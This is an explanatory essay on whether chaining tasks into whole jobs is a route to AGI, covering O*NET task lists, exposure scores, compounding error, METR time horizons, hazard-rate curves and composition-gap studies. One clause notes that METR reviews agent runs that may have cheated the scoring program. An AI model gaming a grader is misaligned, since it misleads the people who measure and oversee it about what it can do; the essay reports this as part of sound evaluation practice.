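# Chaining tasks into whole jobs as a route to artificial general intelligence

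## Tasks, jobs and the claim about general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad human-level ability. One proposed way to reach it, or at least to recognise it, is to have AI systems do whole paid jobs. AI systems already do many individual office tasks well, such as writing a database query, summarising a contract or drafting a slide. A job contains many such tasks, and most of them use the results of earlier ones. If an AI system could do them one after another without a person stepping in, it might do the whole job, and if it could do most jobs, there would be some reason to call it generally intelligent.

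Jobs serve as the yardstick partly because of how AI companies describe their goal. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying a definition like this requires finding out what work consists of and how much of it an AI system can do. Economists had been cataloguing work long before chatbots existed.

### One data scientist, five steps

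*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI. It uses the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds and fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. The question might be why customers in one region have stopped renewing their subscriptions.

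Each of those five things is a *step*, the smallest unit of work under consideration. The size of a step depends on how someone chooses to divide the work. Fetching the data, for example, could be split into finding the right table, writing the query and checking that the number of rows looks plausible. Any claim about how many steps an AI system can complete therefore depends on how finely the work is divided. A *task* is a piece of work with one recognisable result, such as a clean table of customers or a finished report, and it may take one step or several.

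Steps and tasks form a *chain* when later ones use the results of earlier ones. The report depends on the analysis, which depends on the data. If a query silently leaves out every customer who pays by invoice, the analysis and the report will both be flawed, even if the later steps are done well.

The whole run, from the question to the presentation, is an *assignment*, a bounded piece of work that ends in a deliverable. The data scientist's *job* bundles many tasks, which she is responsible for choosing and ordering, and it has no such end. Next month she may get three new questions and have to decide which one deserves the time, and in May the sales director may call about a figure from March. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Work Agents*, a survey of AI systems for office, technical and scientific work, using a property they call work persistence. Some responsibilities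 end when the worker delivers the result, while others stay open because other people still have to approve the result or because later events force somebody to revisit it.

An *agent* is an AI model that works toward a goal over many actions, using tools. The model proposes what to do next. The software around it, called the *scaffold* or harness, gives it the relevant files, runs its queries, stores its memory and handles errors. When an agent loses track of the subscription question halfway through, the fault may lie in the model or in the scaffold. Two tests of the same model can also give different results because the testers used different scaffolds.

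In Demirer and colleagues' example, the data scientist defines the question and presents the findings, while AI fetches the data, analyses it and drafts the report. She checks only the draft report. They call a run of adjacent AI steps like this, where a person checks only the final output, an *AI chain*. The first two steps count as automated and the third, which she verifies, as augmented. A lone AI step can never be automated in this scheme, because a person has to check its output before the work moves on. Since AI works unsupervised only inside a chain, the length of chain it can sustain matters a great deal to whether it can do whole jobs.

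### A job as a list, and a score for the list

Researchers who study jobs in general usually use O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a US Department of Labor database with about 900 occupational profiles. Its information comes from job holders, occupational experts, employers' job postings and other sources. The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 rows, and each task belongs to exactly one occupation. Most users of the file also care about the column that separates core tasks from supplemental ones. A core task has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0.

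O*NET's *Data Scientists* entry lists sixteen tasks. All five steps of the example appear there in some form, from identifying business problems to delivering presentations to management. But the list is alphabetical, so delivering the presentation comes seventh and identifying the business problem comes ninth. O*NET does not record the order in which people do the tasks. Demirer and colleagues needed an order, so they generated one with a language model. As a second approach, they used a different catalogue in which practitioners had written down their business processes in sequence.

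*Exposure* studies score each listed task and add up the scores. Earlier versions relied on expert opinion or crowd workers. The most widely used scores now come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led from OpenAI. Human raters and, separately, GPT-4 sorted tasks into three classes. A task is E1 if a large language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. It is E2 if that saving would require extra software built on top of the model. All other tasks are E0, meaning they have no exposure.

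An occupation's score is then a weighted share of its tasks, with core tasks counting double. Writing $E1$ and $E2$ for the weighted shares in the two exposed classes, the study reports three versions:

$$\alpha = E1, \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5\,E2, \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2.$$

For illustration, if all sixteen of the data scientist's tasks were core and raters put four in E1, eight in E2 and four in E0, $\alpha$ would be 0.25, $\beta$ 0.5 and $\zeta$ 0.75. Using $\beta$, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

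The ratings behind $\beta$ measure whether a person with the model would finish in half the time, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 does not mean that AI can do half of the job. The study deliberately leaves open whether the model helps the worker or replaces her, although in the study's own checks the threshold corresponded closely to a model doing the core of a task or nearly all of it. The human ratings are also only loosely tied to actual jobs, because raters mostly labelled generic activities that several occupations share, often without knowing which occupations those were. One such activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques across a counter and an online merchant who sends confirmation e-mails.

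### Four premises

The route from single tasks to general intelligence needs four premises.

- (A) AI can do the listed tasks one at a time.
- (B) A system that can do each task can do them in sequence.
- (C) Doing them in sequence is doing the job.
- (D) A system that can do most jobs is generally intelligent.

They fail in different ways, and evidence for one is often beside the point for the next.

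Exposure scores offer less support for A than they appear to, because they are judgements about what a model could do and can be produced without observing a model do the work. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, call the conclusions of such measures speculative for this reason. The scores also vary with the model used to rate exposure. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, a review of how policy research uses the 2023 scores, cite a replication by Yin and colleagues that applied the same rubric with three newer models as raters. Mean exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6, and the models disagreed most about supervisory roles and occupations that mix mental with physical work.

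Better evidence for A would be an AI system doing the task with the files and software that a worker would have, and people who do that work for a living finding the result as good as a colleague's. Evidence against A would be listed tasks that systems keep failing under those same conditions. Many tasks have neither kind of evidence yet. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler found that they could turn 149 of the 2,058 core tasks of business, computing and management occupations, about 7%, into a text-only exam with no tools. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 tests of AI agents onto O*NET and found them concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that management work is 88% digital, yet only 1.4% of the test examples fell there. GDPval, a set of 220 work tasks, had the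 widest coverage in their sample. For now, therefore, good results on agent tests are mostly evidence about programming.

Premise A has a further limit. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 task descriptions that involve computer use, compared with nearly 19,000 tasks in the whole database. An agent that works through a computer could do at most part of the list, so "most jobs" in premise D has to mean most jobs done at a computer, unless the argument also includes robots.

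Premise B is close to trivial if "can" means that a system always performs each step correctly. Real systems sometimes fail, so B becomes a claim about how the success rate changes as the work gets longer. A fair test gives the same system the same work in two forms. In one, it gets each step separately, with correct inputs prepared by a person, such as a clean customer table for the analysis and a sound analysis for the report. In the other, it starts from the business question and works from its own earlier outputs. B gains support if the success rate on the whole run stays high as the run grows, and loses support if a system that passes nearly every step alone regularly produces a wrong report. Part of such a shortfall would come from small error rates adding up across the steps. Any further shortfall would mean that the whole job requires something that none of the separate steps did,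 such as noticing in step four that the data from step two cannot be right.

The exposure studies themselves raised doubts about C. Eloundou and colleagues warned that it was unclear whether occupations break down entirely into tasks, that a list may leave out skills which competent work tacitly requires, and that some tasks depend on others coming first. They wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown poorly represented how people work. Lund and colleagues identify the likely omissions as knowledge that nobody can fully put into words, relationships, and the workflow that connects one task to the next. The list in the example has some of these gaps. It has an entry for identifying business problems, but none for knowing that the sales director says "churn" when he means late payment.

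An employer could settle C by removing the person from a job altogether. If an agent took over all sixteen listed tasks and the firm found a year later that nothing had gone undone, that would count heavily in favour of C. The opposite finding would be that the firm still needed the data scientist for work that no one had thought to write down. A completed assignment is weaker evidence than either finding, because someone other than the agent chose the assignment, set its limits and decided when it was finished. A firm's decision to keep the person also proves little by itself, since the reason might be a licensing rule or a client who wants a human to hold responsible.

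Premise D is partly a matter of definition. Under OpenAI's wording it is nearly true, provided that the system is autonomous and better than people at the work. Other definitions have different requirements, and under some of them D could be false even if A, B and C were all true. How a system responds when a job changes is also relevant evidence. Lund and colleagues note that O*NET's updates since 2023 have re-rated, dropped and added tasks. A system that picks up a new duty from the sort of briefing a new colleague would get shows what most people would recognise as general ability. A system that stops working whenever the list of tasks changes, until engineers rebuild it, doesn't have much of that ability, even if it could do the old job.

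### A strong reading and a weak one

People can mean two things by the claim that chaining tasks leads to AGI. On the strong reading, chaining *produces* general intelligence. If a system is good at single tasks, connecting them with a good enough scaffold gives a general system. On the weak reading, filling many jobs is a *sign* of general intelligence, whatever brought it about.

The strong reading needs all four premises, including a demanding form of B, because it holds that connecting tasks will produce general intelligence. The weak reading needs neither A nor B. If a system held jobs in accounting, law and logistics, an observer could take this as a sign of generality without knowing whether it came from chaining or from a new way of training the model. Evidence that long chains break down therefore counts against the strong reading but barely affects the weak one, except that the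 sign may take longer to appear. The failure of C would weaken both readings. The strong reading would lose a premise it needs, and testers relying on the weak reading could no longer infer from a completed list of tasks that a system can do the job. They would have to put the system in the job and wait to see whether it could.

Both readings have trouble with a plausible case in which firms build a separate agent for every occupation, each with its own scaffold, hand-written procedures and checks, and these agents together fill most jobs. It would be odd to call any one of them generally intelligent, and much of the generality would seem to belong to the engineers who worked out each job. A defender can answer that OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems" and so does not require a single system to have all the abilities. That is a fair reading, though it gives up much of what people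 usually want from "general". The better answer is that all of those agents might use the same model, with very little built around it. People can measure how much new engineering each additional job takes, and if that amount falls toward zero as jobs are added, the objection becomes much weaker.

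## How errors add up as a chain gets longer

Premise B holds that a system which can do each task can do them in sequence, and there is some simple arithmetic against it. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors on different steps are independent, and one wrong step spoils the final result. Then it completes a chain of $n$ steps with probability

$$P(n) = p^n.$$

With $p$ at 99%, a chain of five steps succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of fifty 61% of the time, and a chain of five hundred less than 1% of the time. To find how long a chain can get before success drops to some chosen rate $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

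$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, $\ln p$ is close to minus the error rate, so the chain length at even odds of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a chain ten times as long. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the chain from 69 steps to 693, though the gain would hardly show on a test of single steps, which many testers would already have called solved. The right-hand column matters more to an employer. If 99 reports in 100 have to be right, an agent with 99% reliability per step can take only one step per report.

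Real chains break these assumptions. $p^n$ can be too pessimistic, because some steps matter less than others (a clumsy chart title doesn't ruin an analysis) and an agent can sometimes go back and fix its mistakes. But an early error can also make later errors more likely, in which case $p^n$ is too optimistic.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same formula to argue against language models in talks in 2023. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that every token has some chance $e$ of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and that the model can't recover afterward. An answer of $n$ tokens then stays acceptable with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a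 major redesign.

The formula is right, but it doesn't determine the value of $e$. For an answer of 10,000 tokens to succeed half the time, $e$ has to be about 7 in 100,000. That is hard to achieve, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

The weaker assumption in LeCun's argument is that an agent can't recover from an error. A programmer can write a bad line, run the program, read the error message and correct the line, and an agent with the right tools can do the same. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, a step that succeeds 99% of the time effectively succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the chain it can finish with a 50% chance of success grows from 69 steps to 693. LeCun's argument still applies to errors that leave no trace. For example, a database query that wrongly leaves out every customer who pays by invoice produces no error message, so the agent has nothing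 to react to.

### How METR measures a time horizon

There is no agreed way to count the steps in real work, so most of the evidence on long work measures its length in time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the usual measure. A model's 50% *time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

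Measuring a model's time horizon takes two sets of attempts at the same tasks, both described on METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. First, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores each run, and people review runs that may have cheated the scoring program. The suite has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in a statistical reanalysis from Berkeley titled *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the tasks have no usable human timing, so an expert's value is used instead.

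METR fits a curve to the agent's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $p(t)$ the agent's chance of success, the original method assumes

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

The number $\alpha$ measures the agent's ability, and $\beta$ measures how much each doubling of task length lowers its chance of success. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is $1.39/\beta$ doublings shorter. Both published horizons therefore come from one fitted curve.

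A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its timings to what a new hire or freelance contractor would need, rather than someone who knows the project, because the people it pays come to each task with little or no context.

### Readings at 50% and 80%

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original series ended in May 2026 with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. At an 80% success rate, the figure for the same model is far lower. The technology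 writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours, and figures nearer 3 hours also circulate.

METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimating a model's horizon requires both tasks that it can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence to set an upper limit on its horizon, and METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Data were already scarce before that. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from the time of Claude Opus 4.5, counted only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. The note's author had "no idea" whether the true figure for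 Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

The horizon's growth rate is better established than its length at any given time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and more recent accounts give about four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. Extending the trend forward is less certain, since *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that four different growth curves fit the past equally well and then diverge.

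METR responded to its ceiling problem on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evidence on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. The longer tasks should help with the ceiling, but their lengths are partly estimates, and open-ended work is harder to score.

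### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Why can a model do an eight-hour task and fail a sixteen-hour one, if sixteen hours of work is just eight hours of work twice? The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an answer in May 2025. It uses the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of work, given no failure so far. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate for every minute of human working time. If $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

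$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}.$$

This is $p^n$ with time in place of steps, so there is no need to define a step. An agent has the same chance of completing one sixty-minute task as of completing all of six ten-minute tasks. The 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

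The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate $s$, which is $\ln s/\ln 0.5$ times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

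The human results in METR's data didn't fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would put their success rate there at 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, a slip that understates the contrast.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

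In January 2026 Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the hazard change. With the same notation,

$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

The shape parameter $k$ determines how the hazard changes over time. At $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. Above 1 it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model and for humans, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. At $k = 0.6$, the hazard ten hours into a task is about 40% of what it was one hour in. At 0.37 it is about 23%. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but their $k$ showed no clear improvement. Hamilton warns against relying heavily on that result, since the fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data.

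This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because $k$ came out significantly below 1 for every model, with values he reads as clustering around 0.6. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well.

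For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the curves imply the following.

| | Success on a 40-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | 6% | 3 h 13 min | 9 min |
| Typical AI model ($k = 0.6$) | 20% | 1 h 31 min | 31 s |
| Human shape ($k = 0.37$) | 31% | 28 min | under 1 s |

A falling hazard raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. On a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds one time in five, compared with one in sixteen under Ord's first model. But the longest task it can complete with 99% reliability drops from nine minutes to half a minute. The human row shows that the curve can be wrong when extended far beyond its data, since it implies that people fail at least one time in a hundred at everything that takes longer than a second, which is implausible.

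Individual models don't fit either curve exactly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older suite. A constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, and $k = 0.6$ would predict 44. Because of that gap, Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like $k$, but the estimate was similar to those for other models. This puzzled him, and he suspected noise.

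### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a graph at 50% success does not measure reliable performance at all. This is a fair complaint about what a headline horizon means to an employer, who would soon dismiss an accountant who got only half of the month-end closings right. But METR's data can't supply the figure for reliable performance that he wants.

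METR's own curve, which statisticians call log-logistic, is an alternative to the Weibull. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, with METR's slightly better overall. The two are almost identical between 20% and 80% success, but Ord reports that at 99% the Weibull horizon is a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. For the ten-hour agent above, that is the difference between half a minute and ten minutes. The data don't settle which curve is right, and Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data.

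More data of the same sort wouldn't help much. To separate two curves at 99%, testers have to observe rare failures on tasks that the agent nearly always gets right. Those tasks are very short, and METR says that short tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on. Hamilton also estimates that telling apart failure rates around one in ten thousand would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent ones. And if two tasks in a hundred have a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent would score 98%, so the test couldn't give it a 99% horizon.

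METR expects higher-reliability horizons to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at much the same rate. That is right if the whole curve stretches evenly, in which case the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a fixed number of doublings, six at $k = 1$ and ten at $k = 0.6$. If each doubling takes four months, the lag is two years at $k = 1$ and nearly three and a half at $k = 0.6$. At seven months per doubling, it is three and a half years and six years, respectively.

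### From long tasks to long chains

A 16-hour horizon does not necessarily mean that a system can chain sixteen one-hour tasks, for several reasons.

METR's curve compares different tasks, and each run is scored only at the end, with no record of when it went wrong. Hamilton inferred that hazards fall "as the task goes on" because success drops less between four-hour and eight-hour tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Agents that settle in and correct themselves would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in his original essay. If an agent's hazard stays constant within each task, but its half-life is sixteen hours on half the tasks and one hour on the other half, it will succeed on 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would predict 20% for the eight-hour tasks, which is 45% squared. The hazard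 would therefore seem to fall even if the agent never recovered from an error.

There is good evidence that failures come from a mixture of random accidents and features of particular tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were all random accidents that accumulate with length, nearly all of those tasks would have mixed results. For about two thirds of them, the outcome depended on something about the task other than how long it takes people.

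Nguyen and Fithian's work supports the same conclusion. They replaced METR's straight line relating human time to difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, which is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the chance of failure per human minute were constant, an agent that completes 30-minute tasks half the time should complete 2-minute tasks about 95% of the time. But the curve shows that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder than 2-minute ones, so that chance can't be constant. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

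Part of what looks like accumulated error in long tasks is probably a different kind of difficulty. METR describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. That takes memory and a sense of the whole, which a string of short tasks may not require. This is a reason to be wary of inferring an error rate per step from a time horizon.

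The suite's tasks are also more forgiving of mistakes than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that METR's own list of differences from real tasks says very few of its tasks are punishing. The formula $p^n$ describes work in which one mistake makes the whole job fail, and METR mostly doesn't test that kind of work. Horizons also vary widely by subject. In its January note, METR reported similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on seeing the screen, which much office work requires.

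Figures from inside AI companies give a rough check on the shape of the curve outside METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work and 35% of those requiring four to eight. Ord's first model, which assumes a constant hazard, would predict 21% for the second group because its tasks are about twice as long, so success here also falls more slowly than the model predicts. The same model would put OpenAI's 80% horizon at around fifty minutes. Naam estimates 16 minutes from the company's data, even after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes for Google. A falling hazard, or a mixture, fits the results for both shorter and longer tasks better.

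The difference from the benchmark is large, and Naam concludes that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Some of the difference comes from how people measure task length. He notes that an expert in a particular field may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers who supplied its timings, so a company would count the same task as much shorter. But he still finds a gap of more than thirty times between OpenAI's figure and an extrapolation of METR's, which this doesn't explain.

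METR's definition of a long task matters most for premise B. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because separate people could do them in parallel. Much of a job looks like that, or lies somewhere between that and a single long task.

Suppose a software release needs two hundred five-minute fixes, all of them correct, which is a little under 17 hours of work. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would get all two hundred right about half the time, the same as for a single task of that length. With $k = 0.6$, it would still complete the single long task about half the time, but it would get each fix right only 97% of the time, and all two hundred right about three times in a thousand. On average, about six fixes would be wrong, and someone would have to find them.

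## Why a system can pass every step and fail the whole

An AI system can fail a whole problem even when it can do each part separately. This shortfall is the *composition gap*, or "compositionality gap" in most of the literature. A large gap counts against premise B, and tests of single steps won't reveal it.

Ofir Press and colleagues documented this gap in 2022. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes their test, which gave models of the GPT-3 family questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts that each required recalling two facts in a row. The models kept failing questions whose two halves they could answer. A model might correctly answer that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that he was born in 1971, but still give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born.

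### Matched questions and multiplied scores

Khandelwal and Pavlick measure the gap on matched questions. They test a model on each part of a question and on the whole, keep the questions where it gets both parts right, and report the share of those on which it gets the whole wrong. If $A$ and $B$ mean that the model solves the two parts separately, and $W$ means that it solves the whole, the matched gap is

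$$1 - P(W \mid A \text{ and } B).$$

A product gap needs only overall success rates. The $p^n$ formula, with a different $p$ for each step, predicts that a model will solve the whole at a rate equal to its two separate rates multiplied together. The product gap is the shortfall from that prediction:

$$P(A)\,P(B) - P(W).$$

Suppose a model attempts 100 two-part questions. It gets part A right on 80 and part B right on 80, and it gets both right on 70, because questions that are hard in one part tend to be hard in the other. It answers 56 of those 70 correctly as whole questions, and none of the other 30. The matched gap is 14 out of 70, or 20%. The product gap is 64% (80% × 80%) minus 56%, or 8 percentage points. If the model had answered 64 of the 70 whole questions correctly, the product gap would be zero, but it would still have failed six questions whose parts it got right.

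The matched gap is better evidence of what a model lacks, because each failure is on a question where the model got both parts right. But someone has to write every question in three forms. An employer who knows only that an agent fetches the right data 95% of the time and analyses it correctly 90% of the time can still multiply the two rates to get about 86%, and check whether the share of correct finished reports is lower.

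### Two easy steps in one question

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the gap most clearly, with 260 short word problems that each need one everyday judgement followed by one arithmetic operation. In one problem, a garage holds a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and the task is to work out how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones must be stored there. To test the steps separately, the researchers ask which kinds of item belong in the cabinet, and then, in another question, name those items and ask how many there are. The arithmetic question therefore supplies the correct judgement, as a fair test of premise B requires.

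Alazraki and colleagues report that, across 16 models that could write out their reasoning, the average model solved both parts separately on 80% of the problems and the whole on 51%, a gap of 29 points. In a wider set of 61 models, the medians were nearly 75% and 42%. Multiplying each of the 16 models' success rates on the two parts and averaging the results also gives about 80%, so the $p^n$ formula overestimates success on the whole by about 29 points, even for a chain of two steps.

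People showed no such drop. The 45 crowd-workers, who had at least a high-school education and couldn't use calculators, got 84% of the judgements right, 89% of the sums and 83% of the whole problems. Different people answered the whole and the parts of each problem, so this comparison holds only on average. Nine of the 16 models beat the crowd-workers on both separate steps, yet none matched them on the whole problems, where the best model scored 73%.

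The gap depends heavily on which kinds of steps a problem combines. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the same models had a gap of less than one point. On Bamboogle, a set of two-fact questions written by Press's group, they got both facts right 53% of the time and the whole question right 52% of the time. They scored 69% on each fact separately, so their score on whole questions was slightly higher than the product of their two single-fact scores, about 48%.

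Length doesn't explain most of why an everyday judgement followed by a sum is so much harder than two sums. When the researchers padded the judgement questions with the irrelevant numbers, scores fell, but much less than they did on the whole problems. A statistical test of how familiar the text was to the models suggested that mixed problems like these are relatively rare in training data. The researchers also looked at which neurons, or internal units, were active in only two fairly small models. During the whole problem, 39% and 54% of the relevant neurons overlapped with those for the arithmetic step, compared with 3% and 10% for the judgement.

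Plausibly, the models treat the whole problem as arithmetic and skip the judgement. Asking for the judgement separately shows a model that there is a choice to make, whereas in the whole problem it has to identify that choice unprompted. If this is right, part of the composition gap is a failure to recognise that a step is needed, which testing the step on its own can't detect. Similarly, a data scientist's agent might be able to explain which customers a query leaves out when asked, but not check this before starting an analysis.

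### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Noticing which steps to take is part of planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models still fail when they don't have to plan. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the dictionary supplies all the knowledge and the words supply the plan, the task tests only execution, which means carrying out the steps correctly.

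Apart from the two smallest, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error when it had to answer without reasoning first. At a constant 99% success rate per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, even though a single turn was easy for most of the smaller ones too. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Their accuracy fell slightly over time when they added given numbers to a running total, and it fell further when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

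The models also got worse as they went along. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last given, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors alone can't explain the decline. They considered two explanations. A model's *context*, the text it works from, grows with every turn, and models may handle long contexts badly. Or the model's own mistakes in that context may make further mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning.

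To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the conversation, inserting wrong answers at rates they chose, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from length. That loss shrank as models got bigger, and models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were still almost perfect at turn 100. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, even in the biggest models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

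The effect disappeared in the reasoning models they tested. Versions of Qwen3 trained to think before answering were as accurate at turn 100 after a record of only wrong answers as after a record of only correct ones. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect. The researchers suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue the text. These models' earlier reasoning is also deleted between turns, so they may work on each turn afresh.

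Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. Without it, no model, even with hundreds of billions of parameters, managed more than six at 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in every ten thousand steps. But that figure is for very uniform work, and a long list of additions doesn't strictly have to be done in order.

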